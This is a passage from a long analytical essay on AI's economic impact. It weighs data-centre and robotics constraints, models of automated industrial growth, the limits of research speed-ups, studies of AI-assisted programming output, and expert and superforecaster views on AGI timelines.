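Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) also summarises what the IEA report says is slowing construction. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data-centre capacity than the grids can currently support, and the IEA doesn't expect them to build all of it. Memory chips, power equipment and advanced packaging (the step that joins separate chips into one unit) are also in short supply, and the IEA expects these shortages to last for years. Without these shortages, the IEA would project higher electricity use.

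Developers are planning new power plants to get round the grid problem. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports plans for about 180 gigawatts of gas plants linked to American data centres, almost as much as the European Union's entire gas capacity. World data-centre capacity is about 120 gigawatts, and the IEA expects another 120 by 2030, according to Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent* (2026).

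AI data centres have grown much faster than data centres as a whole. The IEA tracked 93 purpose-built AI data centres whose capacity rose tenfold in 24 months to 17 gigawatts, or about 3.2-fold a year. Electricity use by all data centres rose by 17% in 2025. So a favoured part of an industry can grow very quickly while it is still small.

### Ten times the software, and the same building site

Suppose a laboratory has one gigawatt of power, enough to run a million AI workers. Over the next year its software becomes ten times as efficient, so each worker needs a tenth as much power. The number of workers is invented, but the growth rates for power are the two just given:

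| | At the start | A year later, power grows 17% | A year later, power grows 3.2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 1 GW | 1.17 GW | 3.2 GW |
| AI workers per gigawatt | 1 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| AI workers in total | 1 million | about 12 million | about 32 million |

Most of the increase comes from software. A tenfold gain in efficiency has the same effect as nearly fifteen years of growth in power at 17% a year, or two years at the AI sites' rate. The laboratory could use its new workers to write programs, analyse experiments, design machines or give instructions to people. It could instead keep the original million workers and use the other nine tenths of its power for training and experiments.

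Even the fastest large factories take about six months to build, and most take one to two years, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, which gives Tesla's Shanghai plant, built in 168 days, as an example of best current practice. If software kept improving tenfold a year, it would improve almost threefold in 168 days and a hundredfold in two years, so the AI that designed a factory would be badly out of date by the time the factory opened.

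At the end of the year, the laboratory would have up to 32 times as many AI workers. It would be hardly any closer to passing Cotra's test, because people would still be running the power station, making the replacement chips and repairing the cooling system.

### Robots that build robots

Researchers at Forethought reply that AI would make construction much faster. In the sequence they describe, AI first directs human workers, which raises output before there are many robots. Robots then take over the physical work, including making more robots. As automated factories become a larger part of the economy, the physical economy takes less time to double.

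*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought's William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that the number of robots could eventually double every few months. It bases this on the profits that robots could earn and reinvest, and on the fall in their price as production grows. It also notes that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in less than two days. This shows that the laws of physics allow very fast growth, but a self-sufficient AI population would also have to make chips.

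Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed case in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that robots and AI replace all human workers but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, to work out how fast such an economy could reproduce itself.

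The result is a growth rate g, and the economy doubles every ln 2 / g years. If machines run for their current hours, g is about 0.56 a year and the economy doubles every 15 months. If they run around the clock, g is about 0.79 and the economy doubles every ten or eleven months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because an extra factory is useless without extra workers. So people consume about four fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

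The present economy couldn't start growing this quickly, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder models the transition and uses energy production as the best single measure of progress:

| Situation after full automation | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy production, first doubling | about 4 to 5 years |
| Energy production, second doubling | about 2 more years |
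| Whole economy later, reinvesting everything | about 1 year |
| Whole economy later, reinvesting half | 20 months |
| Whole economy later, without fossil fuels | closer to 2 years |

The times for energy allow for construction delays and some growth in consumption. If industry took a year on average to bring new equipment into use and people reinvested only 30% of output, the first doubling would take nearly seven years. Even that would be far faster than today's growth and easily fast enough to count as transformative.

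In Binder's model, the number of robots grows from almost none to about 20 million in four years. Working around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 88 million people with ordinary jobs. Cotra guesses that self-sufficiency would require tens of millions of workers, so there might be enough robots about four years after full automation. This estimate depends on her guess and on Binder's assumption that the robots can do everything the workers did.

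### The weakest assumptions

That assumption about the robots is also the main thing Lee doubts. Binder defends it by arguing that an AI able to do every remote job would need spatial reasoning and real-time control, which are most of what it takes to operate a machine. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, and have also used them to build underwater and perform surgery, so the hardware can do skilled physical work when something intelligent controls it. However, Binder notes that companies used remote control only where a person couldn't be present, so these machines didn't have to be cheaper than a worker.

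Robots in 2026 can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers. Cotra estimates that companies have been making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in six weeks.

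Repair costs could invalidate this calculation. Lee imagines a robot that must return to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. It would save about $5,000 in wages in a week of continuous work, so it would be worth using only if each repair cost less than that, including transport and lost time. Six weeks of reliable work is a modest requirement for a machine, but the robot has to work as well as a person, without someone standing by to help.

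Binder replies to a related worry by pointing out that automation needn't be complete. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from all the other tasks could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This argument is stronger for ordinary manual jobs than for fixing a machine that only a few people in Taiwan understand.

Physical work might also need much more computing power than office work. Binder relies on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. He acknowledges that costs a thousand times higher could seriously slow growth, although he expects them to fall quickly. In a numerical example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), AI automates cognitive work after about 11.5 years but physical work only after about 92, and human workers keep roughly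 half of all income for most of the time between. (Moravec's paradox is that machines struggle with things people find effortless, like picking up a cup.) The 80-year gap comes from an assumption about computing requirements, and faster growth in computing power would shorten it. Binder's model leaves out any such gap, but some gap seems likely.

Chips are another weak point. A commenter on Binder's first post suspected that chip production would be the main constraint on an industrial explosion, since it is extremely complex and takes years to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but said he hadn't looked into it in detail and might be missing a bottleneck within a larger sector. That seems like a serious problem for the early years, because his model of the transition has only 71 sectors, and the shortages the IEA describes are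 in things as specific as memory chips and advanced packaging. Those shortages slowed data centres even though investors put $565 billion into them in 2025.

His estimates could also be too low. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* considers what would change if companies redesigned production for robots, for example by leaving out everything that exists only to accommodate human workers. Growth could then be faster, but construction delays would matter more, because each month of waiting means losing more growth when the economy is doubling quickly.

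Growing robot sales wouldn't by themselves mean that an industrial explosion had begun. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes ordinary robot manufacturing from robot reproduction, and counts all present humanoid production as ordinary manufacturing. It estimates that even a billion humanoids in 2050 would be about a tenth of the human population. That comparison understates what they could do, since a billion robots working nonstop at a person's pace would put in as many hours as 4.4 billion people. But if people still had to run the factories that made them, the robots wouldn't be a self-sufficient population.

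Cotra wants to see graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make. Lee would look mainly at how much the humanoids cost and how easy they are to repair. He said a rapid rise in cheap, reliable humanoids would show he was wrong, even if their hands were still bad, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

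## The wider economy: research speed against broad automation

Most paid work is neither research nor manufacturing. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will have most of its economic effect by doing this other work. They were replying to the heads of several AI companies, including Amodei, who had named faster science as a main benefit of AI. If Erdil and Barnett are right, a research speed-up would be a poor measure of economic transformation even if it spread from AI research to every other science.

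### A fifth of productivity growth

Erdil and Barnett begin with how much R&D has contributed to growth so far. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and Epoch AI's figures divide it up roughly like this:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Privately funded R&D | 0.2 |
| Publicly funded R&D | 0.2 |
| Other gains in efficiency, such as better management and learning on the job | 0.4 |
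| Mostly more machines, buildings and software per worker | 1.1 |

R&D of every kind therefore accounts for about a fifth of the total. In the United States, companies and governments invest about $5 trillion a year in capital, compared with about $1 trillion for private R&D, and employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that automating the work people already pay most for would create the most value. A company also captures only part of the benefit of its research, so it has less reason to buy AI for research.

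If AI made all American R&D contribute ten times as much to productivity growth, its contribution would rise from 0.4 points to 4, and productivity growth would rise from 1.9% to 5.5% a year. That would be extraordinary by modern standards, and Erdil and Barnett agree that fully automating R&D would add at least a few points of growth. But it would still be well short of Nadella's 10%, and it would require a tenfold gain in every field of research, including those where progress is limited by the availability of patients and factories.

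A fifth is probably too low, though. Companies buy more computers partly because somebody invented better ones, so some of the growth attributed to capital in the table comes from research. R&D accounts for half of the efficiency gains in the table (0.4 of 0.8 points), so if all the growth in capital followed from those gains, R&D's share of the total would also be about a half. GDP also undercounts some of the benefits, since people would value a cure for cancer far more than the extra work hours it made possible.

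Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to take over much ordinary work before it takes over research. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. The others involve things like handling toxic materials, running laboratory equipment and directing long studies. An AI that could do all of this, they argue, could also do most other jobs. People would then notice several waves of disruption before growth became explosive.

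This argument fits medicine better than AI research, where most experiments run on computers. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts roughly the opposite order, because AI companies will train their models mainly in skills that speed up their own work. For a year or two, public models might then be much worse at unrelated tasks than they could be, and a teacher or novelist would experience automation more abruptly than a researcher. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace fits this prediction better so far, but it doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett, who were writing about AI that does a researcher's whole job.

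Epoch AI also doubts that automated AI research could keep accelerating by itself. If researchers and computing power can replace each other only as easily as workers and machines do in American manufacturing, it expects the acceleration to end before software becomes ten times more efficient. Nobody knows whether AI research resembles manufacturing in this respect.

### Ten times the research in 0.2% of the economy

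AI research is only a small part of all R&D, so speeding it up alone has a much smaller immediate effect. Suppose it makes up 0.2% of national output, which would be about $60 billion a year in the United States. (The share is invented.) The economy normally grows by 2% a year. AI research becomes ten times faster, but the company hasn't yet deployed any of the results. The increase in output depends on how you value the additional research:

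| Value of the extra research | Increase in national output |
|---|---|
| What the company spends on it | none |
| The old price for each unit of progress | 1.8%, once |
| What an otherwise unchanged economy can do with it | at most 0.2% |

National accounts generally use the first method for research that companies do in-house. The company spends no more than before, so growth stays at 2%. With the second method, the sector grows from 0.2% to 2% of the old total, which would raise growth to about 3.8% in the year of the jump. Growth would then return to 2%.

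The last row uses a formula by the economist Charles Jones, which *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) applies to software. The formula assumes fairly strong bottlenecks. If AI fully automates tasks that make up a share s of spending, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). For s = 0.002 that is 1.002, a gain of 0.2%, even if the research becomes infinitely fast, because the rest of the economy soon has more research than it can use. Automating ordinary tasks that make up 10% of spending could raise output by 11%, over fifty times as much.

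Economic growth might also rise before deployment because building data centres counts as investment, even if the research produces nothing useful.

These figures limit only the immediate effect. The same calculation would have given a tiny number for the few engineers who improved steam engines in the eighteenth century, because it leaves out what other people later did with the engines. A tenfold multiplier could eventually transform the economy, but how soon depends on how quickly people put the results to use.

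### Inventions, products and habits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this will take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which came out in the same month as AI 2027, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* divides the process they describe into four steps:

1. Researchers invent something, such as a new way to train models.
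2. Companies build products that use it.
3. People and firms choose to use those products.
4. Organisations, laws and social norms change to suit the technology.

Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, gives an example from law. A better language model is an invention and a legal research tool built on it is a product, but somebody still has to convince large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and points out that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

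A research multiplier directly speeds up only the first step, invention. If invention takes two years and the other steps take twenty, making invention instantaneous shortens the whole process from 22 years to 20. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because they expect both the benefits and the risks to come mainly from deployment (quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*).

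They give several reasons why deployment will stay slow. Mistakes can do serious harm in areas like medicine and criminal justice. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One newer tool, which predicts sepsis, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when used in hospitals.

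Safety also limits how quickly a system can learn. AlphaZero learned to beat people at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by repeatedly driving and collecting data, but this took over two decades. Each round on real roads could only be somewhat larger than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or institutions. In O'Reilly's summary of their view, the speed of change depends on the pace of adoption, and economic, social and infrastructure factors slow adoption down.

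People can adopt a technology quickly but use it for little of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

### Hiring an AI instead of installing one

The AI Futures Project replies that the most cautious users won't determine how fast AI spreads. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Most of these doctors didn't wait for a hospital to buy and install a system. Today's AI is general and in some ways like a person, so a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal.

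This is a good explanation of why AI spread quickly, but the surveys don't show how much more people got done. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan may make fewer mistakes and still see the same number of patients. The AI Futures Project answers that hours of use aren't a good measure of importance either, because one conversation with an AI could shape a government's policy.

The reply is stronger for future AI. A company that installs new software has to retrain its staff and reorganise their work. An AI that learned as well as a capable new employee could instead read the company's files, ask its colleagues questions and adapt to the way they already work. The company would still have to trust it, and regulators might have to approve it, but much of the reorganisation would be unnecessary.

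Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they and three of the people behind AI 2027 agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as top humans. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed such systems in the next decade, nothing about the outcome would be normal. The remaining disagreement is about whether a laboratory can build them. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need a long period of real-world feedback, which faster research can't replace. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently from experience wouldn't need decades of it.

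Both groups also expected that automating parts of AI research would speed up the whole, "but not dramatically so". METR's later estimate for Anthropic casts some doubt on this, since Anthropic's own policy calls a doubling "dramatic acceleration". Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, but a high multiplier doesn't prove that such a self-sustaining loop exists.

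### Where programmers lose the speed

Software is one of the easiest places for AI to raise output, because programmers adopted it early and their products need no factories. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity in pull requests, batches of code that programmers submit for checking before the company adds them to its product. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI. The control group was colleagues whose AI use didn't change during the same months.

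Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and the company met its target after ten months. The announcement itself made little difference. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to AI, although some of their other methods give smaller estimates. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

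The extra code created a problem for reviewers. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having people check less of the code:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
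| An AI reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

Human review was therefore a bottleneck that the company could partly remove. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't rule out hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain. The result also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because the company handed much of its checking to machines within a year. But it was unusually keen on AI and paid for unlimited use, and a hospital that dropped human checks so readily would be taking a much greater risk.

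It is unclear whether the company made money from this, because the study didn't measure what the additional code was worth. The company's spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, which is small compared with an engineer's salary.

Demirer and colleagues followed the effect closer to the final user. They combined public records from the code-sharing site GitHub with Microsoft's data on AI use, covering more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, since an apparent non-user in the same year might have been using AI privately. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced:

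| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects they worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The 180% increase in commits thus became a 30% increase in releases. This pattern fits a model in which code and the human effort at later stages are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At that value, unlimited input from one stage can multiply the next stage's output by at most (1 − θ)^(−1/3), where θ is the percentage by which that output initially rises when the input rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, unlimited code raises the next stage's output by only 26%.

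The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise on any of them. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, and it covers developers who adopted AI by the end of 2025, before the strongest current models came out.

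Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found an even larger gap between use and output. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code in 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but developers' quarterly output rose by only 3.6%.

Getting more programmers to use AI won't close much of this gap, since over 70% of developers in a 2026 survey that He and colleagues cite already used it daily. Companies need to get more value out of the code or automate the later stages too. These studies show that a real multiplier at one stage of software production can leave customers with little more than they had before. They cover ordinary software, though, so they don't show what the research multiplier is inside an AI laboratory.

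### What growth figures would miss

AI could be important even if the economy grew slowly. The AI Futures Project thinks the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, none of which needs to wait for wider adoption. It reports that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. That is about 0.003% of American output. If the systems it paid for determined the outcome of a war, economists would have seen almost no sign of them in the growth figures beforehand. Nuclear weapons similarly changed relations between states without first speeding up economic growth.

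AI could also help a small group take or keep power. A ruler with enough AI systems might no longer depend on officials and soldiers who can refuse orders. An engineered pandemic would reduce output, so the AI that helped make it would never count as transformative under a definition based on faster growth. Nadella's 10% therefore cannot be the only test of transformative AI. This objection applies less to Karnofsky's definition, which explicitly covers surveillance and autonomous weapons.

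Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that these dangers also require deployment. That's true, but an army can deploy a weapon without waiting for thousands of firms to reorganise.

A research multiplier can give earlier warning than economic growth because it can rise before a company deploys anything. The two groups in Asterisk's statement agree that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and they want the public to learn about the latest capability trends quickly. A multiplier is one way to report such a trend.

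Concentration of power depends more on how companies' multipliers differ than on any one company's multiplier. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its closest rival. If only the leader doubles its pace, its lead grows to 18 months of progress at the old pace after a year. If both double, the lead is still six months of progress at the old pace, which the rival can now make up in three months. A multiplier of two could therefore mean that one company is pulling ahead of its competitors or that all of them are moving faster.

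The multiplier is a weaker warning of wars and catastrophes, because an army could gain a decisive advantage from existing models without any speed-up in research, and a laboratory could double its pace on gradable tasks without building anything an army would want. Tests of whether a model can break into computer networks or help somebody make a biological weapon measure those dangers more directly. The multiplier is still useful alongside such tests because it indicates how long their results will remain current. A result that would have stayed informative for six months at the old pace goes out of date in three when research moves twice as fast.

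None of this helps if the number stays inside the company, as Anthropic's private estimate did in August.

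## How forecasters and researchers read a threefold speed-up

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups of forecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed and how that would affect society. The study was only a pilot, but it is the most direct evidence on whether informed people would treat a large speed-up as AGI or transformative AI.

Eight of the eighteen participants were experts who had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in an area relevant to AI, and three others had research experience in machine learning. The other ten participants were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions. They had finished in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament or had been highly accurate on Good Judgment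 Open, a public forecasting site.

### Six years of progress in two

The forecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. A year of progress would then take four months. Anthropic used almost the same six years as the baseline for its original twofold threshold, and estimated growth at about 35-fold a year. At that rate, effective compute grew by a factor of 35^6 (nearly two billion) over the six years, and a threefold speed-up would mean growing by that factor again in two years.

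Effective compute counts gains from both hardware and algorithms. No single benchmark can compare models that are very far apart, so METR's definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts who judge the models' economic value.

The definition doesn't require AI to be the cause. A huge increase in chip production would count too, but both groups thought a big acceleration in physical computing power unlikely. They considered improvements made after a model's initial training the likeliest to speed up. Their median answers were:

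| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold speed-up before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms people on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

The rise to 18% therefore came from superforecasters changing their minds, while the experts' median barely moved. METR concluded that watching for this ability would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, since the gap shrinks from 12 points to 2.5.

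The experts' figures look odd, though. If AI that beats people at month-long research hardly changes the chance of a threefold speed-up, the experts either already expected AI to get there or thought that something else, such as computing power, would decide the matter. The superforecasters can't have taken it for granted. Anyone who gave both of their medians could put AI's chance of success at no more than 44%, because 18% of 44% is already 8%. (No individual need have given both.)

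Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take about a day. Many participants already expected this by 2027. One thought developers would train their models for the test, perhaps unintentionally. Another thought the test missed the novelty and open-ended planning that matter most for speeding up research. The shadow evaluations a year later supported the second complaint, since the agents did the engineering well and the open-ended research badly.

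METR also asked about a stronger condition, in which a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers. Under that condition, the experts it asked thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. They apparently found it plausible that AI could do researchers' jobs without speeding up progress threefold.

### Does three times faster mean AGI?

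In explaining their answers, the experts generally took a threefold speed-up to imply AGI, which is the sufficiency reading. The superforecasters were split.

The arithmetic partly supports the experts. Suppose, as in the hypothetical laboratory, that half of normal progress comes from algorithms and hardware keeps improving at its old pace. For overall progress to triple, algorithms must improve five times as fast (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 = 3). If labour and computing power matter equally in research, this takes 25 times the labour, so AI must take over at least 96% of the researchers' old work. An AI that could do this would be hard to describe as narrow. But if computing power doesn't hold research back at all, five times the labour is enough. Researchers could then keep up to 20% of their old work, which might include most of the judgment.

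The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen in the wider world. For each of the four extreme events, the experts' median probability was at least 36 times the superforecasters'. The events included a year in which world energy consumption doubled or halved, and disasters on the scale of COVID. METR chose energy consumption because a sudden rise would be a robust sign of very rapid growth and a sudden fall a sign of instability.

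The two groups' estimates of the risk did not converge when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold speed-up. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, but the superforecasters had started so low that theirs rose little in absolute terms. If both groups tripled their estimates, for example, 18% would become 54%, while 0.5% would become 1.5%.

The experts expected AGI to change energy consumption massively. The superforecasters doubted that AGI would do this or cause a COVID-level disaster, because they expected technical and physical barriers and thought people would intervene. A superforecaster could therefore accept that a threefold speed-up meant AGI and still expect no upheaval.

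Doubling the world's energy consumption in one year is also a much higher bar than transformative AI. In Binder's model of an economy where robots and AI do all the work, the first doubling of energy production takes four or five years. A forecaster who accepted that model could call a one-year doubling very unlikely in the early years and still expect a change bigger than the industrial revolution. The superforecasters' low numbers mean they didn't expect explosive change, but they may still have expected AI to have more than modest effects.

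With so few participants, one or two different answers could shift a median noticeably, and on several questions the answers differed by orders of magnitude. METR also saw signs that some participants had understood the definitions differently, and it calls the results only suggestive.

### What AI researchers would watch

AI researchers mostly use other measures. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

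Twenty-two of the interviews covered milestones or evidence that would change the researcher's mind about AI automating AI research. Coding ability came up eight times, often with METR's time horizons as the measure. Demonstrations of autonomous research came up five times. Only three people mentioned a productivity multiplier, and one of them suggested watching for AI that gives researchers a "10x uplift". Another three mentions concerned productivity growth more generally, such as companies no longer needing researchers, but even with these included, productivity came up less often than coding.

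Some of the milestones were very concrete:

- A professor suggested 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, because an AI that could write them could rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard software library for machine learning.
- A PhD student wanted AI to propose a new way of improving models after their initial training and show that it works on a large model.
- A company researcher was waiting for a time horizon of 40 hours, perhaps five doublings away. At the four months per doubling that the researcher assumed, that would be around spring 2027.

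Researchers may mention multipliers less often because multipliers are hard to observe. The participant who suggested 10x called uplift "the actual thing that we all care about" and wanted somebody to measure it inside the leading companies. The same person valued demonstrations, such as an AI training a small model almost entirely by itself, because outsiders can see and understand them. Half of the 20 participants with a clear view on the matter expected companies to keep their best research AI for internal use, which would make a multiplier even harder to observe.

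The few speed-up figures that researchers gave did not describe AGI. One company researcher imagined an assistant that would make them five times as fast at coding. Field and colleagues use this example to illustrate the first of three stages, in which AI speeds up research but people still have to oversee it. AI runs whole research projects by itself only in the third stage.

One startup founder held a view closer to the sufficiency reading. The founder thought rapid self-improvement would become more likely as models' abilities evened out, because a model that is weak at one necessary skill gets stuck there. Current models are "spiky", much better at mathematics than at creative writing, for example. On this view, tracking how uneven models' abilities are could give earlier warning than tracking the pace of research.

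### A split between companies and universities

Field and colleagues also asked about an intelligence explosion that eventually continues without people. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But in 16 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often naming computing power as a possible limit. Still, 20 of the 25 participants counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

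Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would need new ideas. Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. The PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are hugely valuable, and that even people with decades of experience struggle to tell which ones are valuable.

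Each side had an explanation for the other's views. Researchers at companies said they had seen how quickly old objections to AI progress turned out to be wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make you look like a crackpot. Sceptics also pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers admitted that firm believers tend to leave universities to join companies. These pressures make it hard to treat either group as neutral.

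METR's later finding at Anthropic suggests that the company researchers were right to expect a substantial speed-up soon. The finding covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't settle whether AI can have good research ideas. The interviews are a rough guide to opinion in the field, because ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and only one author sorted the answers into themes.

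### AGI forecasts without a multiplier

The best-known surveys and forecasting sites define AGI by what it can do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review these forecasts for the think tank RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. (Language models wrote most of the prose, which the human authors directed and checked.) One definition of AGI they found in use is AI that can automate all or nearly all of AI research, but even this definition doesn't set a particular speed.

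The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is close to DeepMind's Expert level. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system", and its dates below come from July 2026. For comparison, the table also includes a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss.

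| Who | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | 2032 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Panel superforecasters | AI above the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Panel experts | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

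The panel's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and its median estimate of the chance of that is 80%. Its median date of 2050 therefore implies about a 40% chance of AGI by then, so its median without the condition would be later.

Forecasts can depend heavily on how the target is defined. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave dates 69 years apart for machines that can do every task and for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of this gap to the fact that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but they attribute much of it to wording. Rephrasing the same definition can move answers by 10 to 15 years. On Metaculus, changing the target moves the date by only about four years. Metaculus questions need checkable criteria, which Sarma and colleagues think makes them narrower and therefore easier to satisfy than most ideas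 of AGI.

Beliefs about AI progress matter at least as much for the gap with short timelines. Kokotajlo wrote at the end of 2025 that he still expected roughly the events of AI 2027, perhaps a year or two late, which would mean superintelligence by about 2029. That is about twenty years before the panel expects AGI, even though superintelligence is a much higher bar. The higher bar should make his date later, so the difference has to come from his beliefs about AI progress. Beliefs also divided the two groups in the pilot study, on a smaller scale. They answered identical questions but differed by a factor of 2.5 on acceleration and at least 36 on its consequences.

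Forecasts have also changed quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

People can also agree about AGI and disagree about when it will matter. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists, usually inside one company, from its wide deployment and from measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. Large effects could even come before AGI. In an earlier survey, the panel's median expert thought that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century", a decade before the panel's date for AGI, though this is a lower standard than Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial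 revolution.

### More automation at the same pace

Sarma and colleagues regard AI's contribution to AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid capability gains. They also warn that growing automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace, because more research input doesn't guarantee more output.

Suppose a laboratory has to double its research labour every year to keep progress steady, because the easy discoveries run out, but can increase its human staff by only half each year. The labour multiplier from AI then has to grow by a factor of 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33 a year, reaching 2.4 after three years and 10 after eight. By then AI has taken over at least nine tenths of the old research work, but new models improve only as fast as they did at the start.

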